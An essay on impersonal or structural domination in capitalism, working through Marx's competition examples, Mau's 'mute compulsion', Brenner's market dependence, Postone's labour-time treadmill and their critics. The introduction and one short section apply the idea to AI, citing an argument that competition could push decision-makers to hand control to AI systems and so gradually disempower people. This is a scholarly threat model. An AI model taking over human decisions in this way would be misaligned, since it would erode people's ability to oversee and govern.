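# Capital's Impersonal Domination as a Model for AI Disempowerment

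## What it means for a structure to rule its rulers

Impersonal domination is the idea that people can live under a power that belongs to nobody. Social theorists have applied it mainly to capitalism. Karl Marx (1818–1883), the German economist and revolutionary, argued that competition forces factory owners to act in ways none of them chose. Max Weber (1864–1920), the German sociologist, thought that calculation, formal rules and specialised administration had come to confine officials and businessmen as well as workers. Moishe Postone (1942–2018), a historian and social theorist, read Marx as a critic of domination by labour time. They disagree about much, but each describes an order that constrains the people who seem to run it. Some writers on AI now expect that competition to use AI will put everyone, including owners and heads of state, in a similar position.

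### A factory owner who wants shorter hours

Suppose the owner of an English pottery in the 1860s thinks the children in his workshop should work ten hours a day instead of twelve. If he pays them the same daily wage and they work no faster, the labour in every plate costs him a fifth more. If he cuts their pay in proportion, their families lose money they can hardly spare, and his kilns and buildings produce a sixth fewer plates but cost him the same. His rivals keep to twelve hours and the old price, and the buyers go to them. He foresees this, so he leaves the hours alone. Some of his rivals may also want shorter hours, but they make the same calculation about him.

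Marx reports a similar case in *Capital Volume One* (1867). Early in 1863, twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law. They wrote that they deplored the evils of their trade but could not prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". The petition is evidence only of what the firms wanted the authorities to hear, but the law they requested would restrict them too.

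In a later edition, Marx added a case that rests more on employers' conduct. When cotton was expensive, the mill owners of Blackburn in Lancashire agreed to run shorter hours until about the end of November 1871. The wealthier owners, who both spun and wove, used the drop in output to expand their own business and made large profits at the small employers' expense. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign. Employers do not usually fund agitation against themselves, so their support was probably sincere.

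Marx concluded that the treatment of workers does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". His claim is about what an owner's good will can achieve, and it could be true however much good will any owner had.

### Rule by a person, by a group, and by nobody

Domination means subjection to a power one does not control. An enslaved man whose master never beats him is still dominated, because the master could begin tomorrow and nothing would stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) treats slavery, tyranny and men's power over women in patriarchal societies as the standard examples. It finds broad agreement among theorists that such power is social, usually lopsided, in some sense unchecked, and unjust.

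In all the standard examples of domination, one can point to the person who rules. A foreman who keeps a child at the bench until eight in the evening rules that child personally, and if the foreman relents, the child goes home.

A group can rule in much the same way if it can act as one. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Christian List require a ruling group to share certain beliefs, attitudes and intentions. In the encyclopedia's example, students who each loathe their professor are only a collection of people, but they become an agent he has reason to fear once they agree to drive him off campus if he sets another unexpected quiz. Pottery masters would have ruled their trade in this sense if they had sworn to ruin any firm that shortened its hours. The Staffordshire masters had no such pact, and they said that no agreement among them would have worked.

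A structure held them in place, meaning a lasting pattern of rules, positions and incentives that people reproduce by acting within it. In the pottery trade, for example, each master who matches his rivals' prices gives them a reason to go on matching his. Nobody designed that arrangement, and it can continue without anyone wanting it. One can distinguish a structure's rule from that of a person or a group by asking whose change of mind would end it. The foreman could end his own rule by changing his mind, and the members of a pact could meet and dissolve it. But twenty-six firms in Staffordshire had already changed their minds, at least on paper, and the children's hours stayed the same.

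This still differs from bad luck. A drought also limits what a farmer can do, but we call it a form of rule only figuratively. The encyclopedia marks the difference by noting that the shape of social structures is a contingent result of human activity, so people could in principle have made different ones. It also reports the political theorist William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, in which a market can resemble a master. Whatever a producer thinks best to make, he must make what pays most or lose his place to those who do. He can fight the market only by offering something better or cheaper, and every such offer keeps the market going.

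An impersonal structure can still have authors. *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (Hasan, 2021) distinguishes domination by one person over another, as when a boss dominates a worker, from domination by institutions, as when labour law does. Parliaments write labour law, but no one decided the price of plates, so the factory owner's case belongs to the narrower class of structures that no one planned. These are harder to undo because there is no written rule to repeal.

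The other complication is that personal and impersonal rule usually occur together. The child in the pottery works under the owner, who is himself constrained by competition. Nineteenth-century labour republicans, who extended the old republican hatred of masters to the factory, argued that a worker with no land or tools is unfree even before he is hired, because he cannot live without finding a boss. A structure can therefore rule its rulers while they still rule others. It also does not put everyone in the same position. An owner who defied the competition risked his profits and perhaps his firm, while the children in his workshop were losing their health. Philosophers dispute whether "domination" is the right word when no agent dominates, but the owner is constrained either way.

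### Capital, value and accumulation

Capital, in Marx's usage, is money its owner lays out to get more money back. Money spent on a loom is capital if a clothier buys the loom to sell cloth at a profit, but not if a family buys it to weave its own shirts.

Marx also distinguishes value from useful wealth, which people tend to confuse in everyday speech. Useful wealth consists of things that meet some want, such as cloth, iron, corn or watches, however long they took to make. In the section of *Capital* titled *The Two Factors of a Commodity*, he calls these things use-values and holds that they make up the substance of wealth in every form of society. Value is wealth as measured by socially necessary labour time, the time it takes to make a good under a society's normal technique, skill and intensity of work. A weaver who takes longer because he lacks skill therefore does not make his cloth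 more valuable.

In *Capital*, Marx gives the example of the steam-driven loom, which cut the labour needed to turn a given amount of yarn into cloth by perhaps half. A weaver at the new loom made twice as much cloth in an hour, and so twice the useful wealth, but still only one hour's worth of value. No one had given the hand-weaver an order, and he worked as fast as before, but the cloth he made in an hour was now worth half as much.

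Surplus value is the value that workers add beyond the value of their wages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Marx supposes that the goods which keep a worker alive for a day take four hours to produce. The worker's first four hours then replace the wage, and the rest yield surplus value for the employer. On that assumption, the pottery's owner gets eight hours of surplus labour from a twelve-hour day and six from a ten-hour day. Shortening the day by a sixth therefore cuts the surplus by a quarter, which helps explain why employers and workers fought so long over the length of the day.

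Accumulation means turning profit back into capital to make more profit. Marx describes a spinner who invests £10,000, spending £8,000 on cotton, machinery and the like, and £2,000 on wages. At the end of the year the yarn sells for £12,000. If he reinvests the £2,000 surplus on the same terms, it brings in £400, and if he then reinvests the £400, it brings in £80.

Those figures follow one line of descent only, because the original £10,000 goes on yielding £2,000 every year as well. Taken together, a spinner who reinvests everything has capital growing by a fifth a year:

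capital after *n* years = £10,000 × 1.2ⁿ

That gives £14,400 after two years and a little over £20,000 after four. A neighbour who started level but spent all his profit on living well would still have £10,000, and his competitor would be twice his size. This calculation assumes a steady rate of profit, buyers for all the extra yarn, and a ready supply of cotton and spinners. Marx himself notes the need for extra materials and workers. Even so, the example helps explain his remark that competition compels the capitalist "to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it", since even an owner who only wants to keep his position may have to grow.

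### How much rests on the labour theory of value

The labour theory of value is the claim that the socially necessary labour time in a commodity determines its value. Most economists reject it, and David Calnitsky and John Clegg say that commentators on Marx now widely dismiss it too, in *Defending the Labor Theory of Value* (2025), their interview with Duncan Foley, an economist who defends the theory.

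The objections are serious. Marx argued that if two goods exchange for each other they must have some third thing in common, and that labour is the only plausible candidate. Critics deny both steps. They also point out that if only labour creates surplus value, trades that use a lot of labour ought to be more profitable than trades that use a lot of machinery. Marx's spinner pays £2,000 in wages and makes £2,000 of surplus on a capital of £10,000, a return of 20 per cent. A tailoring firm with the same capital and £6,000 of wages should on the same terms earn 60 per cent. Real industries do not show this pattern, and if they did, investors would move into tailoring until the gap closed. Marx saw the problem and answered that prices depart systematically from values. His mathematics had technical faults, which later economists found ways to correct, but by then the link between labour and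 price had become so indirect that many readers saw little reason to believe in it.

The economist John Roemer raised a third, deeper objection. Marx held that labour power, the worker's capacity to work, is the one commodity that yields more value than it costs. Roemer showed that giving another commodity, such as corn, the same role produces a theory of identical form, so the formal argument does not single out labour.

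Some accounts of impersonal domination do not depend on the labour theory of value. The pottery owner's predicament depends only on costs, prices and rivals, so an economist who rejects the theory can accept every step of it. Weber's argument about calculation and administration does not use the theory either. On some views, the charge that owners exploit workers doesn't need it either. Cohen (1979) argued in *The Labour Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation* that the two ideas have no bearing on each other. Roemer restated exploitation as an unequal exchange of labour for goods. By his definition, someone who works eight hours for a wage that buys at most a coat made in four is exploited, whatever determines the price of coats.

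Postone's account depends more on Marx's labour theory of value. He holds that labour time, as the measure of wealth, itself dominates people in capitalism, so he needs some version of the theory, even if he does not need it to explain prices. Any argument that profit must disappear once machines replace workers also depends on the theory, because it assumes that only human labour creates a surplus.

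### The claim about AI, and three questions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without human work and thought, and that AI able to replace both would remove that reason. Competition would then push decision-makers at every level to hand more and more over to AI, and those who refused would lose their positions to others who went along.

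The resemblance to the pottery owner is clear, but it doesn't establish much. Anyone who claims that a structure rules its rulers, whether in Staffordshire or in an economy full of AI systems, needs to answer three questions.

To explain why a structure binds people, we have to say what happens to a person who departs from the pattern, and who or what brings it about. Saying that the system requires conformity is not enough. The pottery owner would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Elsewhere, people might conform because of the threat of hunger, dismissal or a hostile neighbouring state, or because their habits are so settled that nobody thinks of departing from them.

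Actors differ widely in how much slack they have, meaning how far they can depart from competitive behaviour without losing their position. An owner whose name lets him charge more for a plate could perhaps afford the ten-hour day. Another could sell his factory and live on the proceeds. The children's families had no such choice. An owner's departure may also change nothing for anyone else, since the buyer faces the same rivals.

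The Staffordshire masters asked for a law to end this compulsion, but Marx's history of the English Factory Acts suggests that a law would have left much of it in place. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and they had almost no effect. The Act of 1833 did limit children between nine and thirteen to eight hours a day in the textile mills, but the owners moved them through shifts so complicated that the inspectors could not keep track. Even a law that every owner obeyed would have stopped only the competition over hours. The owners could still have undercut one another through wages, machinery and the pace of work. Any proposed remedy therefore has to specify whether it would end the pressure on hours, competition among owners, or production for profit altogether.

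## Marx on how competition compels the capitalist

In chapter 12 of *Capital*, Marx uses invented figures for an unnamed commodity to explain how owners undercut one another with better methods of production.

### One owner doubles his output

The figures are in old English money, with twelve pence (12d) to the shilling (1s). Marx assumes that an hour's labour adds 6d of value, so a twelve-hour day adds 6s. A day's labour yields twelve articles by the usual method. Each uses up 6d of materials and tools and takes an hour to make, which adds another 6d, so it sells for 12d. The owner sells the day's twelve articles for 12s. He spends 6s on materials and tools and 5s on wages, and keeps 1s as surplus value.

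One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same twelve hours. Each still needs 6d of materials, but the 6s of new value is now spread over twice as many articles, at 3d apiece. Each of his articles therefore has 9d of value in it, compared with 12d for everyone else's. He would like to keep charging 12d, but he has twice as many articles to sell and can find the extra buyers only by lowering his price. In Marx's example he charges 10d. He then takes 20s a day, and after paying 12s for materials he has 8s left instead of 6s. The wage is still 5s, so his surplus has risen from 1s to 3s.

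On Marx's figures, a rival who keeps to the old method loses money, though Marx does not work this out himself. The rival's twelve articles, sold at 10d each, bring in 10s. Materials take 6s, which leaves 4s towards a wage of 5s. He loses a shilling on every day's work until he adopts the new method or gives up.

Once all the owners have adopted the new method, an article normally takes an hour and a half of labour, counting the labour in its materials, and its value is 9d. Marx says the innovator's extra gain then vanishes, which on his figures means the price has fallen to 9d. The innovator now sells twenty-four articles for 18s, uses materials costing 12s, and has 6s left, the same as before he introduced the method.

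| | Articles a day | Price | Takings | Materials | Left after materials | Wage | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners use the old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| The innovator, while he is ahead | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 8s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival still using the old method | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 4s | 5s | −1s |
| All owners use the new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |

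The innovator has ended up with the same surplus he began with, but he cannot return to the old method, because at a price of 9d it would lose him 2s a day.

Buyers gain because they pay a quarter less. Employers in general may gain too, if the article is a necessity for workers. In Marx's example, cheaper necessities reduce a day's wage from 5s to 3s, which raises the surplus on a day's labour from 1s to 3s in every trade. He adds that an owner who makes shirts more cheaply need not be aiming at lower wages. The owner wants the temporary gain in his own trade, and labour becomes cheaper for all employers when many owners do the same.

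### What survives without the labour theory of value

Most of this argument depends only on costs and prices. The old method costs 11d an article, 6d for materials and 5d for wages, while the new one costs 8½d. An owner whose costs are 11d cannot survive for long on a price of 10d, whatever determines value. Marx quotes a 1720 pamphlet on the East India trade in which a tradesman whose neighbour sells cheaply "must contrive to sell as cheap as he". The pamphleteer reasons this way without any theory of labour beyond treating it as a cost to be saved.

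The final price of 9d depends on Marx's theory. An economist who rejects the theory would expect the price to fall until it just covered costs and an ordinary return on capital. That price might or might not be 9d. It would depend partly on the cost of the new equipment, which Marx sets aside by holding the materials and tools used up in each article at 6d.

The innovator's 8s is awkward even within the theory. Marx first says that the innovator's workers create 6s of new value in a day "and no more". When the articles sell at 10d, he says that exceptionally productive labour creates more value in the same time than average labour. But if the innovator had found enough buyers at 12d, the same calculation would give 12s, so the value his workers create in a day seems to depend on the price he gets. Calling the additional 2s a temporary profit avoids this difficulty without weakening the argument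 about compulsion.

Competition also still forces laggards out of business, and it can force out owners who kept up with their rivals. Suppose ten workshops together sell 120 articles a day, and all ten double their output, for a total of 240. If buyers want only 180 at the new price, a quarter of the output goes unsold, and some owners may have to close even though they doubled their output like the rest.

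The example assumes that rivals can copy the method and that a daily loss will eventually put an owner out of business. But an owner with a large private income could lose a shilling a day for years.

### Dependence on the market

People bought and sold in competition with one another long before capitalism, so competition alone can't explain why a low price ruins a producer. The historian Robert Brenner attributes the difference under capitalism to market dependence, meaning that people can get what they live on only by buying it. *Mute Compulsion* (2019), a thesis by the philosopher Søren Mau, sets out Brenner's view. For Brenner, whether producers own their tools matters less than whether they have some source of subsistence outside the market.

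A peasant household that grows its own food can carry on as before and still eat, even if a neighbour learns to grow corn with half the labour. But when a weaver owns his loom and buys his bread, a neighbour who learns to weave with half the labour brings down the price of cloth, and the weaver has to match it or go hungry. Other people's methods now determine how he must work, even though he has no employer and owns his means of production.

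Feudal lords faced peasants of the first kind. According to Brenner, it was usually not in a lord's interest to separate his peasants from their means of subsistence. Since they could feed themselves, he had to use force or the threat of it to get a surplus out of them. Brenner attributes the peasants' possession of land to villages that organised politically to defend it.

Brenner also distinguishes vertical relations, between those who extract a surplus and those who produce it, from horizontal relations within each group. The child's relation to the pottery owner is vertical, and the owner's relation to his rivals is horizontal. Mau argues in his thesis that many Marxists define capitalism by the vertical relation alone and so leave out competition. Workers and owners both depend on the market, though the dependence is less harsh for the owner, who at least has his pottery works to sell.

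### Mute compulsion

In chapter 28 of *Capital*, Marx writes that workers are subject to what the standard English translation calls "the dull compulsion of economic relations". Most of the chapter is about an older, more overt kind of compulsion. Marx recounts that an English statute of 1547 made anyone who refused to work the slave of whoever denounced him as an idler. From 1349, Parliament set maximum wages. Under an Elizabethan law, an employer who paid more than the maximum went to prison for ten days, and a worker who accepted it went for twenty-one. Parliament repealed the wage laws in 1813, but Marx thought employers hardly needed them by then. Workers could live only by working for them, so direct force was necessary "only exceptionally".

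Mau (2021), in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, builds a general theory on this passage. He considers "dull" a mistranslation and prefers "mute" to describe a power that people do not immediately see or hear. He distinguishes three ways to make people do things. Violence works on their bodies through pain or the fear of it, and ideology works on what they take to be just, natural or inevitable. Economic power works on their surroundings, rearranging the material conditions of life so that they must act in a certain way to survive.

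In Mau's account, a worker can leave any particular employer but not employers as a whole. Employers compete, and each has to meet cost standards that they collectively set. Mau therefore extends Marx's phrase from workers to everyone, including capitalists, though he does not treat the two positions as equal. He argues that the market could not organise all of production unless a large class of people had to sell their labour, and that competing owners still share the surplus this class produces. He borrows Marx's description of these owners as "hostile brothers" dividing loot.

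Exercising this power also tends to strengthen it. Once an owner has divided a craft into small repeated tasks, a worker trained in only one of them can hardly earn a living outside a workshop. Artificial fertiliser, hybrid seed and cheap shipping can make a whole region's farming depend on distant suppliers and buyers, without any single event at which the farmers lost their independence. Mau thinks people often fail to recognise this sort of change as power partly because, unlike a police raid, it doesn't happen at a particular time and place.

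In Marx's view, economic slumps have a similar effect on owners. When sales fall, firms compete harder and some go bankrupt. The survivors buy the bankrupt firms' machinery cheaply, which lowers their costs and makes it harder for everyone still in the trade to keep up.

Mau offers a conceptual scheme, and he says that establishing how far economic power has replaced violence over time would take extensive historical research. He also accepts that the state still guarantees property and money in the background. This qualifies the idea that nobody rules the ruined owner. Although no official set the price that ruined him, he loses his works because a court will enforce his debts.

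### The capitalist as personified capital

In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx says that individuals appear in the book only as "personifications of economic categories", and he does not hold them responsible for the conditions that formed them. He considers only what they do in their economic roles. The spinner with £10,000 may be devoted to music or to his daughters, but Marx writes about him only as a man who has to make a profit on his money.

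In chapter 24, Marx compares the capitalist with a miser. Both want wealth for its own sake, but in the miser this is a personal quirk, while in the capitalist it is "the effect of the social mechanism", in which he is one of the wheels. In the example of the 24 articles, an owner has to adopt the cheaper method whatever he wants. Here Marx goes further and says that the owner's position also shapes what he wants.

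Marx partly explains how competition compels the capitalist in chapter 12 of Capital, where he writes that the laws of capitalist production reach the individual owner as "coercive laws of competition" and enter his mind as motives. This could happen through selection, if owners who care little for profit go out of business and those who care a great deal remain. It could also happen through habit, if an owner who must watch his costs every day comes to care about them. Marx does not distinguish the two, though selection, unlike habit, does not require anyone's character to change.

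Marx calls these laws external because an owner faces them as facts outside himself, mainly other people's prices. They can work against statutes. Marx reports in chapter 10 that, after the Factory Act of 1833, some mill owners who had obeyed it repeatedly petitioned Parliament about the "immoral competition" of "false brethren" who broke it. Obeying the Act had put them at a disadvantage in the market. Their complaints, along with pressure from the factory workers and party politics, helped bring about the stricter Act of 1844.

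Owners understood the danger of wearing out their workers but could ignore it. Fresh workers kept arriving at the mills from the countryside, and an owner who spared his own workers would not have stopped other owners from wearing out theirs. Marx compares the owners to speculators who all know that a crash must come, each hoping that it will fall on his neighbour after he has got his own money out.

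### Whether competition creates the drive to accumulate

Marx often writes as if competition only enforced a tendency that capital already has. In chapter 12 he says nobody can analyse competition scientifically without first grasping "the inner nature of capital", just as the apparent motions of the planets make sense only to someone who knows their real motions. Mau quotes a similar line from the *Grundrisse*, Marx's notebooks of 1857–58, in which competition "executes the inner laws of capital".

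Marx seems to give competition a larger role in chapter 24, where he says that an owner must extend his capital merely to preserve it. If so, competition is enough to explain the owner's conduct without an inner law.

Competition doesn't explain the innovator in chapter 12 as easily. When he doubled his output, every owner was selling at 12d, so nobody was undercutting him and he could have gone on earning his shilling a day. Marx says he acts for the extra gain. He may also have feared that another owner would move first, but that fear makes sense only if another owner might not be content with his current profit. At least one owner has to want more, or be thought to want more, before competition can force the rest to follow.

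Marx's definition of capital explains part of that first motive. Someone who lays out money to get more back wants a gain, whether or not he has rivals. But the definition doesn't specify how large a gain will satisfy him or what he will do with it. Marx allows the owner some freedom here, and in chapter 24 he describes dividing the surplus between investment and personal consumption as the capitalist's "deliberate act".

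Marx illustrates the point with Dr Aikin's 1795 account of Manchester's history. Early in the eighteenth century, a manufacturer who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect all his neighbours to remark on it. In the last thirty years of the century, manufacturers spent freely, and their trade had grown large enough to support it. Marx adds that some display of luxury eventually became a business necessity, because it helped an owner get credit. The neighbours' remarks were a different kind of pressure from competition, because an owner who ignored them would have lost some standing in the town but would not have been undersold.

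On this evidence, competition forces an owner to reinvest at least enough to keep up with his rivals' methods. What he does beyond that depends on his own ambitions and those of the people around him. Competition can make people who lack the wish for profit behave as if they had it, but it does not create the wish. An owner without rivals might still pursue profit, but no competitor would punish him if he stopped.

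### The objection from monopoly

Suppose the innovator patents his method and sells at 10d, driving his rivals out of business. As the only seller left, he faces no pressure to lower the price to 9d, so he keeps his surplus of 3s a day.

The monopolist can also afford the shorter day that the pottery owner could not. If his workers do ten hours for the same 5s, they make 20 articles, which sell for 16s 8d. After 10s for materials and 5s for wages, he keeps 1s 8d, more than he earned before his invention. In a competitive trade, where the price is 9d, an owner who shortened the day on the same terms would have no surplus. The monopolist's workers do twelve hours only because he prefers it.

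If such monopolies dominate an economy, personal rule seems to have returned. Mau notes that Lenin described the capitalism of his day this way, with a few hundred "kings of finance" reigning over society from the top of the banks, the monopolies and the state. According to Mau's thesis, the theory of monopoly capitalism was one reason readers neglected Marx's account of value until the 1960s.

Marx expected competition to gather capital into fewer hands, so Marxists cannot dismiss monopoly as an accident. They can reply that a monopolist still competes with firms in other trades for investment. Mau makes the related point that competition distributes the total surplus among the different branches of industry. Investors who can earn more elsewhere will not fund a monopolist who gives up profit to shorten his workers' hours. This pressure constrains a firm that has to borrow or sell shares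 much more than an owner who finances himself.

Another reply is that monopolies seldom stay safe. Mau describes how railways, container ships and other improvements in transport merge separate markets, so that firms compete across great distances. A pottery that is the only supplier in its county may lose that position when a railway arrives. A patent-holder is better protected, at least until the patent expires or someone invents a different method. Monopolists therefore remain exposed to pressure in the long run, but in the meantime an owner may have a good deal of slack, depending on his debts, his patents and the cost of transport in his trade.

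The objection gives little reason to think the workers are better off in either case. A monopolist can choose to treat them better, but they still have to sell their labour to live, and with his rivals gone they have fewer employers to sell it to.

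## Postone on domination by labour time

Moishe Postone thought the compulsion in capitalism had a deeper source than competition, which a monopolist with a good patent can ignore for years. In his main work, *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), he argues that capitalist societies measure wealth in hours of labour, and that this measure constrains factory owners and workers alike. He calls the result abstract domination, meaning domination by impersonal social forms that people themselves create.

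### From labour to a measure, and from the measure to a necessity

In a village of serfs, custom and the lord decide who ploughs which field and who gets the grain. Postone contrasts this with a society in which nearly everyone produces for sale. A weaver there sells most of the cloth he makes, and the baker who feeds him may not know him. The weaver gets bread because he has done work he can exchange for it, not because of kinship or rank.

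Weaving turns yarn into cloth in any society. In capitalism, it is also how the weaver gets what other people make, and baking or digging coal would serve that purpose just as well. Marx called labour concrete insofar as it makes a particular thing, and abstract insofar as it counts simply as labour. In *Rethinking Marx's Critical Theory*, Postone treats abstract labour as a social function that labour has only in capitalism, where it links people as custom and open command do in other societies.

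If people deal with one another through their labour as such, they cannot compare their contributions in yards of cloth or tons of coal, which have no common unit. But all the products took labour to make, and labour of every kind can be measured in time. Postone therefore relies heavily on Marx's distinction between value and useful wealth, which he calls material wealth. Material wealth depends on knowledge, organisation and the weather as well as on labour, while value depends on labour time alone.

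People also distribute material wealth and value differently. Postone (2014) argues in *Tempo, trabalho e dominação social*, the Portuguese edition of his book, that a society whose wealth is material has to assess and distribute goods openly, through tradition, power, conscious decisions or some view of what people need. Value requires no such judgement, because it is measured in the exchange itself.

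Suppose weavers normally take three minutes to weave a yard of cloth. A slow weaver who takes four gets credit for three, so he receives the full value of his hour only if he works as fast as the others. The average becomes a norm that the weavers produce themselves, since each one who speeds up shifts it a little, yet each faces it as a fact he cannot change. In a 1995 essay excerpted in Winn's *Postone on power, structure and agency*, Postone says that this applies to capitalists as well as workers, despite their great differences in power and wealth.

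He also says that such domination has "no determinate locus", so nobody can point to the person or office that exercises it. It may not even look like domination. A weaver who works late will say, truthfully, that he needs bread, but this doesn't explain why he must now weave twice as many yards of cloth to buy a loaf as he used to.

### Why he does not start from class or the market

Postone uses the term "traditional Marxism" for any view that defines capitalism by private ownership and the market. In this view, the factory is a neutral instrument that capitalists happen to control, and a socialist state could take it over and run it for everybody. He objects that this would change who gets the products but not how people make them. If planners still counted wealth in labour time, managers would still have to get as much as possible out of each hour. He thinks this is roughly what happened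 in the Soviet Union.

Postone accepts that owners exploit workers, but he thinks exploitation is only part of what Marx was explaining. Feudal lords exploited their peasants too, but without comparable pressure to raise output per hour.

Postone's evidence is mostly historical. *The Current Crisis and the Anachronism of Value* points out that average growth in the advanced capitalist countries more than doubled in the middle of the twentieth century and declined after the early 1970s. Western governments expanded their welfare states in the first period and cut them back in the second, whichever party held office. Communist countries, he says, followed a variant of the same course. He infers that something outside their control constrained all these governments.

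The pattern counts against explaining these changes by the wishes of particular parties or owners. It is much weaker evidence that the constraint was labour time, because these governments also faced the same oil prices, traded with one another and copied one another's policies. Postone planned to examine these changes in detail but never completed the books, as Calhoun notes in *Moishe Postone and the Transcendence of Capitalism*.

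### The treadmill effect

Suppose an hour's weaving yields 20 yards of cloth, and a new loom raises this to 40. The table gives value in minutes of socially necessary labour and leaves out the yarn and the wear on the loom.

| | Yards in an hour | What each yard counts for | What the hour counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weavers use the old loom | 20 | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| One weaver has the new loom | 40 | 3 minutes | 120 minutes |
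| The new loom has become normal | 40 | 1½ minutes | 60 minutes |
| A weaver still uses the old loom | 20 | 1½ minutes | 30 minutes |

Like Marx's innovator, the first weaver to get the new loom keeps his gain only until the loom is in general use. He then has to weave 40 yards to produce the same value as 20 yards did before. If another invention raises the normal output to 80 yards, he will have to weave 80. Postone and Brick call this the treadmill effect in a 1982 article, which Winn quotes in *The treadmill of capitalism*, and say that capitalism "must constantly accumulate to stand still".

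Marx's hand-loom weavers are in the bottom row, because an hour of their work counted as half an hour once the steam loom had spread. A weaver who had lived on the value of ten hours' work would have had to work twenty to produce the same value. He had to weave twice as much cloth as before to be credited with one hour of labour, though the length of the hour itself had not changed.

If people had measured their wealth in cloth, the new loom would have let them choose between making twice as much cloth and working half as much. Postone and Brick argue that value removes the second option. The hour of labour remains the unit of wealth however much cloth it produces, so society still needs people to work those hours.

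This overstates the case somewhat. Full-time workers in rich countries work far shorter days than the mill hands of the 1860s, so people have taken part of the gain in productivity as free time. Postone could answer that they have taken much less than the machines made possible, and that most of them still need a job to live.

The treadmill gets steeper when owners want more surplus value out of the same day. Take the pottery's twelve-hour day again, with four hours to replace the wage and eight of surplus. To get nine hours of surplus, the goods that the worker lives on must take three hours to produce instead of four, so productivity in the trades that make them has to rise by a third. The next extra hour of surplus requires a further rise of a half, and the one after that requires productivity to double. If *p* is productivity as a multiple of its starting level, then

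surplus hours = 12 − 4/*p*

which approaches twelve but never reaches it. Postone concludes that the pursuit of surplus value tends to make productivity grow faster and faster, and with it the quantity of goods produced and raw materials used up.

The arithmetic holds only if the working day stays the same length and workers keep buying the same goods. If wages buy more as productivity rises, the surplus may not grow at all, and Postone says that wages rose dramatically in the decades after the Second World War. The formula also doesn't show that productivity will rise as fast as owners would like, since engineers may not know how to build a machine twice as good even when owners need one.

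### What this adds to competition

Marx's example of the owner who makes 24 articles instead of 12 shows why each firm adopts a better method. Postone is interested in the cumulative effect of many such episodes. On the treadmill, each round of competition among weavers raises the normal output per hour, and the next round starts from that higher level. The weavers therefore can't keep working in much the same way for decades, as two inns competing for the same travellers can. Over time, they produce more cloth with less labour in each yard.

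No participant chose this direction. The first buyer of the new loom wanted a temporary gain, and the others wanted to stay in business. Together they halved the value of a yard of cloth, though none of them wanted to.

Postone says that the treadmill comes from measuring wealth in labour time, and that competition only spreads the pattern. Nesbitt, in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject*, admires Postone's book but explains each turn of the treadmill by competition, since firms that don't adopt the new technique go out of business. Both could be right if measuring wealth in labour time sets the direction and competition forces firms to follow it.

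Competition then matters more than Postone allows. A weaver with no rivals could hold his price and shorten his day, like the monopolist with his patent. The new norm would bind him only if someone else enforced it, such as a planner who set his hourly quota. Abolishing competition therefore might not end the treadmill, but the time measure doesn't sustain it without enforcement.

### Value critique in Germany

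A group of German Marxists, of whom Robert Kurz (1943–2012) became the best known, had begun to develop a similar approach, called value critique (*Wertkritik*), before they read Postone. In a tribute included in Autonomies' *In all revolutions up till now the mode of activity remained unchanged* (2018), some of them recall how one of Postone's essays on antisemitism astonished them in the late 1980s. They were then arguing with traditional Marxists over the same issue, whether to criticise labour itself or defend it against its exploiters.

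Kurz's essay *The Crisis of Exchange Value* (1986) distinguishes labour that produces useful things from labour that produces value, a distinction the treadmill also depends on. The German school emphasises breakdown more than Postone does. *Marxism and the Critique of Value* (2019), an English anthology of its work, presents value as fundamental to capitalism and so contradictory that it produces crises. Kurz expected automation to bring capitalism down. Postone was more cautious, and a 2016 interview with him in *Crisis and Critique* is titled *That Capital has limits does not mean that it will collapse*.

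### Whether classes and struggle disappear

In a long review, *Moishe Postone's Time, labour and social domination* (2007), the libertarian Marxist magazine Aufheben accuses Postone of setting aside the most important fact about workers, that they own nothing to work with. Marx begins *Capital* with a simplified picture of independent producers who exchange what they make, so their labour is a means of getting other people's products. But a mill hand doesn't own the cloth he weaves, so he can't exchange it. He has neither a loom nor land, so he sells his capacity to work to the mill's owner, who need not work at all.

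The reviewers conclude that Postone attributes the position of a small independent producer to everybody. They reject his theory because it cannot distinguish between the compulsions faced by "a top manager, a shopkeeper and a waged worker".

Aufheben's reviewers are right that the mill hand goes to work because he has no other way to feed himself. If he had a field that fed him, the normal time for a yard of cloth could fall to one minute without driving him into the mill. The time norm explains how much he has to produce once he is there, and it can explain the owner's conduct as well as his. The reviewers partly concede this when they say that the capitalist too must give up his will to capital and its laws, although he grows rich by doing so. This shows that an owner can be constrained, but Aufheben's account is a better guide than Postone's to who suffers from the constraint.

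Aufheben also says that Postone reduces class struggle to a minor part of a nearly mechanical process. Stoetzler disagrees, arguing that Postone treats it as a driving element of capitalism. In Nesbitt's explanation of how this could work, conflict with workers pushes owners to apply science and machinery so that they need less labour. For example, a strike that wins a shorter day may lead the owner to buy faster looms. On this reading, struggle has large effects, but one of them, speeding up the treadmill, is unintended. Nesbitt still thinks the place of class struggle is perhaps the most urgent question Postone left.

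The charge that people's agency vanishes in Postone's account is only partly fair. He holds that the labour-time norm exists because of how people work and exchange, so they could in principle live by a different measure. He also says that overcoming capital would widen the scope for political choice. But he lacks a convincing account of who would overcome it. Traditional Marxists expected the working class to act for itself and take over production, whereas Postone thinks that wage labour helps sustain value.

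### Whether he needs the labour theory of value

Postone replies to this objection partly by changing what the theory is about. In his reading, Marx was mainly describing a kind of wealth peculiar to capitalism, not explaining prices, so evidence that prices stray from labour times does little to undermine that reading. Postone also grants that Marx doesn't prove in the opening chapter of *Capital* that labour time measures value. He thinks the rest of the book justifies the measure retrospectively, by using it to explain how capitalist production develops.

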